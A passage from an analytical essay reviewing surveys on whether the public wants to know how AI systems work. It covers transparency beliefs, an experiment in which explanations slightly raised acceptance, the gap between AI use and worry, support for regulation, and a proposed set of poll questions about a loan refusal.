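Eom and colleagues came closer to asking about AI's inner workings. They asked respondents whether generative AI systems "are transparent about how they produce content". 24.5 per cent agreed, 46.3 per cent disagreed and 29.2 per cent did neither. The question measures what people believe about AI systems, not what they want from them. Someone might find chatbots opaque and not mind, as many people do with their cars. The question also appears in only one survey, so the answers can't show a trend.

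Britain may have better evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), the second round of a survey first run in 2022/23, covers particular uses of AI, including systems that assess whether someone will repay a loan. This helps because the term "AI" covers so many technologies that a question about AI in general can miss what people think about each, as two of the institute's researchers explain in ADR UK's *What do people really think about AI?*

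Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, took the same approach in an experiment with representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems in fields such as finance, health and employment. Adding a plain explanation made people slightly more willing to let the systems decide, but they still had worries, especially about privacy. The effect would probably have been larger if a lack of explanation were the main reason for people's reluctance.

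### Which kind of fading the answers fit

If people stop asking how AI works, it may be because they are satisfied, have left the question to experts or are resigned. So far there is little sign of satisfaction. In the Rutgers survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48 per cent of those who used it every day. Frequent users in the Annenberg survey were less pessimistic overall, with 29 per cent expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But the two groups were about equally pessimistic about jobs (57 and 58 per cent) and privacy (69 and 68 per cent).

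People do want to delegate the oversight of AI. In the Rutgers survey, 59 per cent favoured strict regulation of AI and 25 per cent minimal regulation. But delegation also requires some belief that the experts are doing the work, and most Americans don't yet have the confidence in AI's inspectors that airline passengers have in theirs. In the summer of 2026, 68 per cent of Annenberg's respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and even among frequent users the figure was 63 per cent.

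People are using AI more without worrying about it less, which looks like resignation. Turow and colleagues interpreted similar findings about online privacy that way. Nearly a third of employed people told Rutgers that their job requires them to use AI, so some of the increase in use was not a free choice. But the rise in anger is hard to reconcile with resignation, since people who have given up on changing something don't usually get angrier about it. None of the American polls described here reports questions about control like those Turow's team used to measure resignation.

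A simpler reading is that people's use of AI doesn't contradict their worry about it, because they use chatbots that they chose and find helpful, and worry about systems that others will use on them. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without supervision on loans, hiring, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, between 45 and 54 per cent thought AI should have no role.

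The Rutgers figures suggest that people may also stop asking how AI works because they think they already know, a reason the three kinds of fading leave out. The share who said they understood the basics rose from 50 to 59 per cent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. Yet people asked to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate scored 48 per cent on average, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose an answer. Daily users scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. If this continues, fewer people may ask for explanations without understanding AI any better or having better grounds for trusting it.

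To find out whether interest in how AI works inside is fading, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same questions every year about one decision, such as a refused loan. The pollster could ask these five questions. Would you want to know that the bank had used AI? Would you want the main reasons for the refusal? Would you also want to know how the model calculated them? Would you still want to know how it calculated them if an independent inspector had approved the model? Do you think you could do anything with the answer? The second and third questions have to be separate because people may want the reasons but not the calculation, and Nussberger's definition of "explainable" covers both. The pollster could then offer everyone a real explanation and record how many open it.
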